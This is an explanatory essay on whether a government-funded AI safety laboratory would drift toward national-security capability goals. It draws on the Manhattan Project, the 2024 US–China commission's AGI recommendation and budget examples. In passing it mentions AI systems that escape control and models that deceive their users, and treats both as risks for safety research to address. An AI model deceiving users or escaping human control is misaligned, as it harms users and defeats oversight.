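# Drift of publicly funded AI projects from safety research toward national-security capability goals

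## The argument that a government safety lab would be redirected

Governments already fund some research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and a number of writers want them to fund much more. The most ambitious proposal is a public laboratory that would build the most capable AI systems of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do today, but with safety as its purpose and no shareholders to satisfy. A common objection is that a government might redirect such a laboratory toward gaining a national advantage, because AI matters to armies and intelligence services and the United States and China treat each other as rivals in it.

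No government has yet founded a frontier safety laboratory (a frontier lab trains the most capable general AI models of its time), so the evidence is all indirect. It comes from older public programmes, the theory of technology races, and the short histories of the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

The case for public money starts with the cost of building leading AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading general-purpose model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Staying at the frontier costs far more than any one training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in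 the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Donors cannot keep up with that pace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main private funders of AI safety, whose projected giving for 2026 totals roughly $1.9 billion. That overstates AI safety funding, because some money is counted twice and the largest entry, $1 billion from the foundation Coefficient Giving, also covers other catastrophic risks. Even the full total would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing at the rate You reports.

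AI companies raise money from investors, who expect it back. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that developers who feared what commercial companies would do with AI started both firms, but that market incentives then captured these firms too. If the markets reject the two firms, Schneier and Sanders want the United States to nationalize them and run their research as national laboratories overseen by Congress.

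In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mainly by public money, with the single mission of defending humanity against AI systems that escape control. He warned that government money may come with conditions, because governments could try to use advances in AI for military or economic dominance, or against their opponents at home.

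### The four premises

Spelled out, that worry becomes an argument with four premises, which goes by the name of the redirection argument in what follows.

1. States pay for frontier AI mainly in order to lead their rivals.
2. While a rival seems close, safety work and capability work compete for people, computing power and time, and the funder favours capability.
3. The funder can change a laboratory's goals after founding it.
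4. No charter holds against that.

A government safety laboratory would probably end up working to win a race in which each side would cut precautions rather than let the other finish first.

For the argument to show that a laboratory would "probably" lose its purpose, each of its four premises must be very likely. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Each would need a chance of about 84% to bring the total to 50%. A laboratory might still lose its purpose in some other way, so this figure is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate, but doubt about any one premise substantially weakens the conclusion.

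The first premise is supported by the fact that few states could pay for a frontier laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that a few firms in two countries produce the most capable models. They add that those two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power and that almost no other state could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The two governments best able to found a frontier laboratory are thus the ones with the strongest reason to race. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that an American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work) would most likely try to build it before the country's adversaries do.

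Even proposals that begin from safety also appeal to geopolitical rivalry. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for a large public AI laboratory because Europe cannot rely on foreign, profit-driven companies to make frontier AI safe, but in the same passage it also cites strategic autonomy and better responses to cyberwarfare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a joint project partly to help its members preserve their sovereignty and gain influence in world affairs. Ministers who vote to fund such a laboratory will also be voting for those aims.

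The counterexample comes from Schneier and Sanders, whose public laboratories would serve citizens with open models and have no rival to beat. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Those labs are evidence against the premise as a claim about public AI in general, but weaker evidence against it as a claim about the frontier, where none of the three countries competes. The Manhattan Project comparison and a US commission's 2024 recommendation, both in the next section, are the first test of the premise, and the section on the Genesis Mission provides another.

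Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what their makers intend, or to find out where they do not. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing for dangerous behaviour. Capability research is work meant to make systems able to do more. The two compete for chips and time, both of which are scarce. Chips being used to train a larger model are not available for interpretability experiments, and a rival may catch up during each extra week of testing.

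A government lab could be redirected without anyone acting in bad faith. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a project that gets inconclusive test results and may then accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". That claim concerns rules for companies, but a government lab's funder would have the same argument against the lab's own precautions.

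Hastings-Woodhouse also notes a serious counterargument, that one government project could set a single threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful domestic competitor would gain from it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the related point that a slowdown is easier to arrange with fewer developers. It also warns that an American national project would probably alarm other countries and could spur China into an arms race. Centralisation might therefore end the race between domestic developers while intensifying the one between countries. Which effect is larger depends on how races work, which the section after next covers.

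On the third premise, there is little dispute that governments have the power to redirect a laboratory. They can put heavy pressure even on companies they do not own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, recounts a clash earlier that year between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A government would meet less resistance from a laboratory whose budget it sets and whose director it appoints. The Centre for Future Generations gives its proposed laboratory an expert board called Mission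 Alignment, but leaves ultimate control with the member countries.

It remains unclear how often governments use this power, and for what purposes. Separate sections cover the relevant evidence from earlier cases of redirected public research and from the records of the US and UK institutes.

The fourth premise is the most absolute, and as worded it is probably too strong. Legislators can repeal any ordinary statute, but repeal takes time and votes, and some arrangements make it harder. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project's main decisions. Bengio proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out aims of dominance, so that no single country could quietly change the project's goals for all of them. The redirection argument still works with the weaker premise that no charter a government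 would actually agree to could hold for long against a strong wish to break it. The section on safeguards tests that premise.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't support leaving safety to private companies, because Schneier and Sanders' complaint is that companies drift too. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) finds a weakness in each kind of institution: bodies inside government are politically fragile, university centres depend on university politics (Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024), and industry-funded bodies tend toward consensus. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes every form of public ownership, from nationalisation to government shareholdings, because officials would then choose which firms and technical solutions to support. His objection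 would apply even to a government laboratory that never drifted from its safety purpose.

### The forms that public money takes

How much a government could redirect depends on what its money has bought.

Grants are the lightest form of government involvement. Researchers keep their university posts, and the funder chooses the subjects for each round. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million attached to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), pools contributions from companies and foundations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. If a ministry lost interest in alignment, it could stop offering the grants, and the researchers would take their skills elsewhere.

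Government institutes employ their own staff inside a department. The main examples are the American and British AI safety institutes, both set up in 2023, which mainly test models that companies have built. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the appeal for researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

National laboratories are larger and more permanent, and in the United States several of them design nuclear weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes that these weapons laboratories build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", which would also help them foresee how adversaries might use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a civilian version, a federally funded research centre free of commercial interests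 that would help the Department of Commerce carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. Such a centre would still follow whichever administration held office.

Under a contract, a government buys defined work from a private organisation. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, for example, proposes that governments fund companies that design, test and certify safeguards but never build AGI themselves.

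A government frontier lab would train the models, but no state has one. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation proposes a partial step toward one, in which the US government would pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value so that researchers learn what models can do years before they are profitable to build.

The redirection argument is strongest against this last form, a frontier lab. Grant-holders and certification companies have little that a defence ministry could use against a rival, but the lab would have trained models, a computing cluster and staff who know how to build the next system. Models built for safety experiments can also do other jobs. Access to the most capable systems makes the lab useful for safety research and also worth redirecting.

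### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting shift in a project's actual work away from its founding purpose, whether or not its stated purpose changes. Redirection is drift that the funder deliberately causes. Drift can also happen without anyone choosing it. If ministers ask every month about cyberattacks and never about interpretability, managers will hire accordingly, and after five years the institute will be doing different work. The relevant drift here is toward a national-security capability goal, which means giving a state stronger AI, or stronger military or intelligence uses of it, than its rivals have.

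An open change of policy is one of several things that can be mistaken for drift. An elected government may announce that it now cares more about leading in AI than about its dangers, and voters can judge it for that. The announcement alone is not drift, because staff may carry on as before under a new slogan, or the government may put its new programme in a separate agency and leave the old one alone. If the project's work does change to match the announcement, the project has been redirected, but that does not make the change wrong. A government may be entitled to redirect its own laboratory. The redirection argument only implies that people who found or join one for the sake of safety should expect this to happen.

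An institute that loses half its money and does half as much of the same work has shrunk without drifting. A cut does cause drift if it falls on alignment research alone and spares the work the defence ministry favours.

A project founded to do dual-use work, which serves both civilian and military ends, does not drift by doing that work. Nor can a project drift from a safety purpose it never had, however much it comes to serve national rivalry. The second point matters for the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme of AI for science, because its founding purpose is in question.

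### Five signs and two hard cases

Since a stated purpose can stay fixed while the work moves, an outsider needs several things to look at. Five are usually visible to some degree:

- Stated purpose, as the statute, charter or mission statement gives it. Changing the words is cheap, so this sign is weak alone, in both directions.
- Division of money between safety research and everything else.
- Reporting line: which official the head of the project answers to, and who can dismiss that head.
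- Publication. A project that used to publish its methods and results and now briefs only officials has changed its audience.
- Measure of success, which is whatever the project's leaders must show in order to keep their budget. It may be the most telling of the five, because it decides what staff drop when time runs short.

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force makes policy and runs no laboratory, so its creation is not a case of drift. Moving a safety institute from a commerce or science ministry to an intelligence chief would be a clear sign of drift.

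Testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons is a hard case for all five. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends testing whether a model could walk an amateur through designing and deploying a bioweapon from start to finish, and wants further development to stop if it could. Such tests are safety research by the definition above, because they show where a system does what its makers do not intend. They are also security evaluation, the testing of AI models for help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. An intelligence service would want the same results for its own reasons.

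The clearest sign of whether a government safety lab has been redirected toward national-security capability is how it measures success. A safety team counts the dangerous abilities it found and got removed, while a redirected team counts how far domestic models lead foreign ones in biology. The reporting line is the next most useful sign, since a safety finding should reach the model's developer, who then has to fix the fault, rather than only people who want to know what the model could do for them. The lab's stated purpose doesn't settle the question, because "reducing the risk of catastrophe" covers both motives, and neither does the budget, where the tests appear as one line whatever their use. Secrecy is weak evidence because no responsible team would publish dangerous instructions, and Bengio, whose concern is entirely with safety, wants much of the research on defences against rogue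 AI kept confidential.

A government safety institute can test AI models for weapons risks without drifting from safety research, but it may drift if it does little else. Suppose it had also studied whether models deceive their users, and let that work lapse over some years while the weapons tests grew. Every remaining project would still be safety research, but only the work that security officials also wanted would have survived. This narrowing is more likely than open conversion to weapons work, and harder to see. It is reasonable to ask whether it has happened at the American and British institutes.

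The other hard case is a hypothetical institute that spends $60 million of its $100 million budget on safety research in its first year. Some years later, it spends $80 million of a $500 million budget on safety research.

| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $100m | $500m | 5 times |
| Safety research | $60m | $80m | up by a third |
| Everything else | $40m | $420m | 10.5 times |
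| Safety share | 60% | 16% | down 44 points |

Defenders of the institute will cite the amount it spends on safety, critics will cite safety's share of the budget, and both will be right. The amount affects how much safety research gets done. It rose from $60 million to $80 million, and the public has gained if $80 million still buys more than $60 million used to. That is far from certain, because the cost of leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year. The share indicates what kind of institution this has become. Of the $400 million in new money, $20 million, or 5%, went to safety. When the safety staff and the rest of the institute want the same computing cluster in the same month, the director has a strong incentive to side with the rest, which has a budget of $420 million. On this evidence, the institute has drifted from safety research, even though its safety researchers have more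 money.

Shares can also mislead, because they depend on where a government draws the boundary around an institution. If the government moved $380 million of the other spending to a new agency, the institute would have $120 million, $80 million of it for safety. Its safety share would have risen from 60% to 67%, though the government would be paying for the same work as before the move. A reader can use the institute's own share to judge whether it has kept its purpose. Judging whether the state is putting speed ahead of safety requires adding the two budgets together and asking how much of the $420 million goes to making AI more capable, because that spending may create more work for safety researchers than an extra $20 million can pay for.

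## The Manhattan Project comparison and the 2024 commission recommendation

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In July 1945 it tested a bomb in the desert, and three weeks later the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

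People who want governments to do more about AI often call for "a Manhattan Project", whether they want AI built faster or more safely. The comparison is relevant to the first premise of the redirection argument, that states fund frontier AI mainly to lead their rivals, because the atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state funding a new technology for that reason. But the rival that prompted the Manhattan Project dropped out before the bomb was finished.

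### How the bomb project's purpose moved

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Many scientists, some of them refugees from Hitler, later joined the project to make sure he would not have the only bomb. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a weapon. Work at Los Alamos did not slow down after that discovery or after Germany surrendered the following May.

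Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave when he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Forty years later, he wrote that he thought the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and meant to argue about the bomb's use after the test. Others, he wrote, hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a group of physicists at Los Alamos, said long afterwards that he wished he had stopped to think when Germany fell, and that leaving had not crossed his mind.

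Rotblat also recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Groves's later testimony supports this recollection, which would be weak evidence by itself. He told the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. The committee that oversaw the project had discussed a Japanese target, the fleet at Truk, as early as May 1943.

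The Manhattan Project's purpose may have shifted from deterring Germany to defeating Japan and gaining an edge over the Soviet Union, or the people in charge may never have shared the purpose that many of the scientists believed in. The record partly supports both readings, since officials in Washington also feared Germany. The second is more uncomfortable for anyone thinking of joining a government safety laboratory, because it means there was no change of direction for staff to object to.

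Some of them did object, but late and without effect. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department a memorandum now called the Franck Report. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that an unannounced attack would cost the United States the trust it needed for international control of the bomb and would start an arms race, in which the American lead would last only a few years. Days later, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Franck's group was right about the arms race, but it could only advise the government. The board of experts with binding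 authority that Hastings-Woodhouse wants for an AGI project would be an attempt to give experts the power that Franck's group lacked.

None of the five signs of drift would have revealed the change of purpose. The assignment to build a working bomb, the money, the reporting line to Groves, the secrecy and the measure of success all stayed the same through Germany's defeat, even as the original reason for the work disappeared. The Manhattan Project was a weapons project from the start, so it cannot show how a state treats a safety laboratory. It does show that a project set up to beat a rival may never require anyone to check whether the rival is still competing.

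### What the comparison can mean

A writer who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI may have in mind the original's speed, scale, secrecy, central control, single goal or competition with a rival. Other large public projects, such as the Apollo programme and the European physics laboratory CERN, have some of these features but not others.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
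| Speed | About 3.5 years | About 8 years | About 10 years to build its largest machine |
| Scale | About 0.4% of US GDP at its peak | About 0.4% of US GDP at its peak | About $475m a year for that machine |
| Secrecy | Secret even from most of Congress | Mostly public, landings on live television | Open publication |
| Control | One general | One civilian agency, NASA | A council of member states |
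| Goal | A working bomb | A landing before 1970 | Basic physics, with no end point |
| Rival | Germany, then Japan and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union | None |

The figures for speed and cost come from *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), which examines when a crash programme could deliver AGI. A peak of 0.4% of GDP would have meant about $80 billion a year at the time. In the same terms, the Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year and the international ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion. Several countries shared the cost of such projects, and Levin and Maas attribute the gap in spending to strategy, because none of the cheaper projects had the geopolitical urgency of the bomb or the Moon landing. Two cases are a small sample, but they support the first premise in one respect, since the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two research efforts that reached that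 size, both had an enemy to beat.

Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo was a race against a rival, but it was conducted openly and everyone could see when its goal had been met. Once Americans had landed on the Moon, the government cut the programme and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. A safety laboratory funded because of competition with a rival could expect similar cuts if the rival fell behind.

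People who want a public AI laboratory without a race usually propose CERN as the model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its convention keeps it out of military work (see the section on safeguards). Its weakness as a model is its small budget. Levin and Maas estimate the full cost of running its collider at more than $1 billion a year. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about nine days.

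### When a crash programme can work

Levin and Maas mainly argue that a crash programme mostly wastes its budget if it starts before the "runway", their term for the period when money can buy rapid progress. They use "surface area" for how readily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932, they argue, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on separately, such as separating uranium isotopes and shaping explosive charges. In their judgment, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started too early with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of what would now be called AGI.

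In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AI had not reached the runway. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology firms could have paid far more if anyone had shown them a convincing plan. They proposed watching for a laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted vastly greater funding, since that would suggest it had found ways to use the money. This has now happened. Anthropic's computing bill alone is about $40 billion a year, half of what Levin and Maas took as Manhattan scale. The companies and their investors may be wrong, as DARPA was, but they are behaving as though the path to AGI were known.

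On the same figures, the Manhattan Project comparison no longer implies a project far larger than private ones. For Levin and Maas, a Manhattan-scale AGI effort would need ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond private means. Ten times Anthropic's present rate would be about $400 billion a year, five times the $80 billion they started from. A government AGI project at the old Manhattan scale would now be competing with private companies that already spend comparable sums.

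Their argument also has a consequence for safety that they do not draw. A crash programme is better suited to problems that researchers already know how to break into parts. Researchers know, at least for now, how to turn chips and data into more capable models, but they disagree about what the sub-problems of alignment are, let alone how to divide them. If so, a laboratory with a very large budget and a deadline could immediately put most of its money to use on capability but only some of it on safety, and its spending would shift toward capability even if no one ordered it to. However, much safety research, especially testing and interpretability, needs computing power and could use far more than it gets.

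Levin and Maas also warn that once a government believes it could sprint to AGI, it has reason to think its rivals could too. It may then start early as a precaution, even if none of these states had sought AGI for dominance.

### One image, opposite aims

In a May 2023 Politico essay, the economist Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and slow the race among themselves. The government would also build highly secure data centres and require the companies to cooperate on alignment and test risky models there. Outside scientists would get facilities for studying large models, and the government would get a platform for training advanced models for its own use, which Hammond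 saw as a hedge against corporate power.

Hammond's plan borrowed the Manhattan Project's central control, security and urgency. The rivalry he wanted to stop was between companies. Even so, his plan would have left the state with secure data centres, the leading companies' cooperation and a system for training its own models. These assets make a laboratory worth redirecting, and a later administration could have kept them and dropped the safety protocols.

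Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the comparison differently a year later. In "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect the technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. He imagined companies working closely with the government, in an arrangement more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation. He wanted the United States to win, and he thought winning would help safety. A country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time to get alignment right, he reasoned, but a country only two months ahead could not.

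Hammond saw racing as the danger, whereas Aschenbrenner thought a comfortable lead would allow time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's argument is coherent, but it requires a government to give up part of its lead voluntarily when that lead seems most valuable. After November 1944 the Manhattan Project had no German competitor, but its leaders did not slow down. The parallel is imperfect because they were still at war with Japan.

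The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional doubts that either version compares AI to the right technology. It suggests that AGI may be to armed forces what electricity and computers have been, a general technology that improves weapons and supply lines, and asks how wise a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been. On this view, a crash programme to build a single device would miss most of what matters about AI. The newsletter grants that the comparison fits better where Aschenbrenner applies it to infrastructure, since he expected data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion.

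### The recommendation of November 2024

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Its twelve members report every year. The *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commission marked as the most important. In the first of the ten, the commissioners asked lawmakers to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to build AGI.

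The commission recommended two measures. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the associated funding, at a pace consistent with "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It should also direct the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which puts its orders ahead of other customers'.

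As Hyperdimensional explains, the rating would put the programme first in line for Nvidia's chips, American data-centre capacity and electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize private property. Researchers outside the programme, including those who study AI safety at universities, would presumably have waited behind it. The second premise describes competition for chips inside a laboratory, and the rating could spread that competition to the whole country.

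The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first criterion but not the second. The Manhattan Project's staff could tell they had finished when the bomb detonated, but under this definition of AGI, officials could declare success early or keep the programme running indefinitely.

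The recommendation does not mention safety. It calls for no alignment research or testing for dangerous behaviour, and it sets no condition under which the programme should pause. The omission is more striking because product safety runs through the rest of the report, which has a chapter on unsafe Chinese consumer goods. Another of the ten main recommendations would let the US Consumer Product Safety Commission order recalls when Chinese sellers fail to respond. The commissioners may have expected the companies or the executive branch to handle AI safety. The recommendation itself sets a purely national-security capability goal, with success defined as reaching AGI first.

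All twelve members voted for the report, and *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) presented the vote as a sign of strong bipartisan consensus on China. The vote covered the whole report, so it cannot show how each member felt about AGI. Hyperdimensional suggested that a few of them may have slipped in the AGI recommendation to test public reaction. Its wording seemed out of keeping with the rest of the report, which mentioned neither AGI nor the Manhattan Project anywhere else, even in the detailed chapter on technology competition. The wording also differed between the USCC website, where AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, and the executive summary, where it would "surpass" them.

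Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been a senior national security adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He argued that everyone in AI was heading toward AGI and that the United States needed to get there first. By a Manhattan Project he meant contracts with industry, which he said was how the government had built the bomb and reached the Moon. He had a point, since companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the wartime project. His proposal would therefore have left the companies in private hands rather than create a public laboratory.

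The Axios interviewer asked how Kuiken had weighed the risk of people losing control of AGI. He replied that most people would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. He did not address whether any owner could control AGI. The Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, said in the same interview that he was not worried about the lack of regulation at that point and would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

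Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made the most definite claim about China. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). At the time, Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

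### How good was the evidence for a Chinese race?

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a rebuttal on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the passages that recommended building it, and nothing to support Helberg's claim. China's leaders had said they wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the 2017 government plan that set this goal covered industrial output, applications and regulation. Its target for the core industry was close to what market forecasters expected. Lovely argued that wanting a large AI industry is different from trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it actually had far fewer.

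Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These weaken confidence in the authors more than they weaken the argument, since someone can get a product name wrong and still be right about China. His main point is stronger, and the Commission's own findings support it. In the chapter on emerging technologies, the USCC judged that the United States led in AI models, in total computing power and, with its allies, in advanced chips. It described China's progress across the main parts of the competition as mixed. A reader of that chapter alone would conclude that the United States should protect its lead, and might not think of a crash programme.

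One reply is that public evidence could not settle the matter, because the commissioners received classified briefings and may have known something they could not publish. They put some of what they learned in a classified annex. Lovely acknowledged that official Chinese statements prove little either way. After readers objected that a 2017 plan did not reveal private intentions in 2024, he agreed that it was not the best guide. But he still thought it significant that the commission had recommended a race without producing evidence of one.

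Kuiken's own defence is stronger, because it does not depend on evidence that China was racing. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Weeks before his interview with Axios, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. Levin and Maas had made a similar point in 2020, arguing that if democracies miss the signs that AGI has come within reach, an authoritarian state might rush to build it in secret and dominate the world. If the danger is that large, a government might reasonably guard against it even when the odds are low.

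Starting an AGI programme as insurance against a hidden Chinese one can make a race more likely. A rival who hears the United States announce a race has a reason to start one, and can also appeal to the possibility of surprise. If the lack of evidence for a Chinese programme is a reason to assume a hidden one, no finding about China could give Americans a reason to stop. Szilard and Einstein's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, on similar grounds, but the project it helped to start continued after the fear was found to be groundless. An AGI programme founded on Kuiken's argument would need someone responsible for checking whether the rival is really racing, with the power to act on the answer.

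The Commission's later work has only partly borne out Helberg. USCC's staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but attributes China's AI strength to its factories, where companies use open models and collect industrial data from that use. Because such models need less computing power, controls on advanced chips might do little to stop this. In November 2026, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) findings on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, described near-frontier performance at a low price and a state strategy of making other countries dependent. The findings attributed much of that progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. Together, the two documents describe a capable rival competing on price and adoption. They do not describe a secret sprint toward AGI, though they do not rule one out.

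### What followed

The public text of the Commission's next list, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), no longer includes the AGI programme. One entry on advanced technology competition refers readers to a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether the annex includes it. The public entries on AI are narrower. For example, the commissioners recommended tracking technology for advanced chips and a system in which Chinese customers could rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them.

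The form of the 2024 proposal did survive, but for quantum computing. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, with significant funding, a new software institute and a focus on uses that include codebreaking. For that recommendation, the Commission "presumes that China is actively racing" toward quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. The Commission had turned Kuiken's reasoning about surprise into an explicit assumption, which is at least more candid than Helberg's statement of fact.

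USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the AI "tech stack" (the layers from chips to applications) and China's use of data for economic and military ends. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners released it on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and its main themes were AI, chips and data security. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Commission found that the Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that China is still well behind in computing power, largely because of US export controls.

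Congress has not created the AGI programme that the Commission recommended. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading (including the technologies that might lead to AGI), what adversaries might do with it, how the Pentagon should adopt and govern it, and how people can keep the ability to override such systems. This is much smaller than a Manhattan Project, and it is better on safety than the Commission's text because it covers human control. But the committee's purpose is still military capability, and commanders want human control of weapons for their own reasons.

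The chairmen's foreword to the House committee's report instead compares Chinese AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that spread through American networks before Congress paid to have it removed. Under the heading "Build the American Alternative," the chairmen propose competitive American open-weight models as the remedy. The Manhattan Project comparison returned in November 2025, in President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission.

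The 2024 recommendation deserves attention even though the Commission only advises, because the Commission's ideas have become law before. The commissioners note that a 2018 act adopted many of their 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken says the Commission raises emerging issues before busy legislators get to them. He credits it with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill on Chinese biotechnology that had not passed when he spoke. Some of these ideas take years to become law, but a dramatic Chinese advance could quickly revive the 2024 recommendation, whose text is already drafted.

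### What the first premise gains

The first premise concerns why states pay, and the Commission's text is good evidence of what persuades people in Washington to ask for public money on this scale. Twelve commissioners from both parties signed a report that asked for a frontier AI effort, and the only reason it gave was to lead. If they had thought safety would win votes in Congress, they could easily have added a sentence about it. But the commissioners did not control the money they were recommending, the proposal came from one commissioner and had almost no supporting argument, and Congress did not fund it. A body created to watch China was also always likely to see AI as a contest with China. A science committee might have answered the same question differently.

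Congress's inaction could count for or against the premise. Legislators may care less about leading in AGI than the commissioners do, or they may care a great deal but see no need to pay because American companies are already racing with private money. In the second case, public money would be most useful where companies spend too little, and safety research is an obvious candidate. A government that wants to beat China can therefore still fund safety work, as long as that work is cheap compared with the race.

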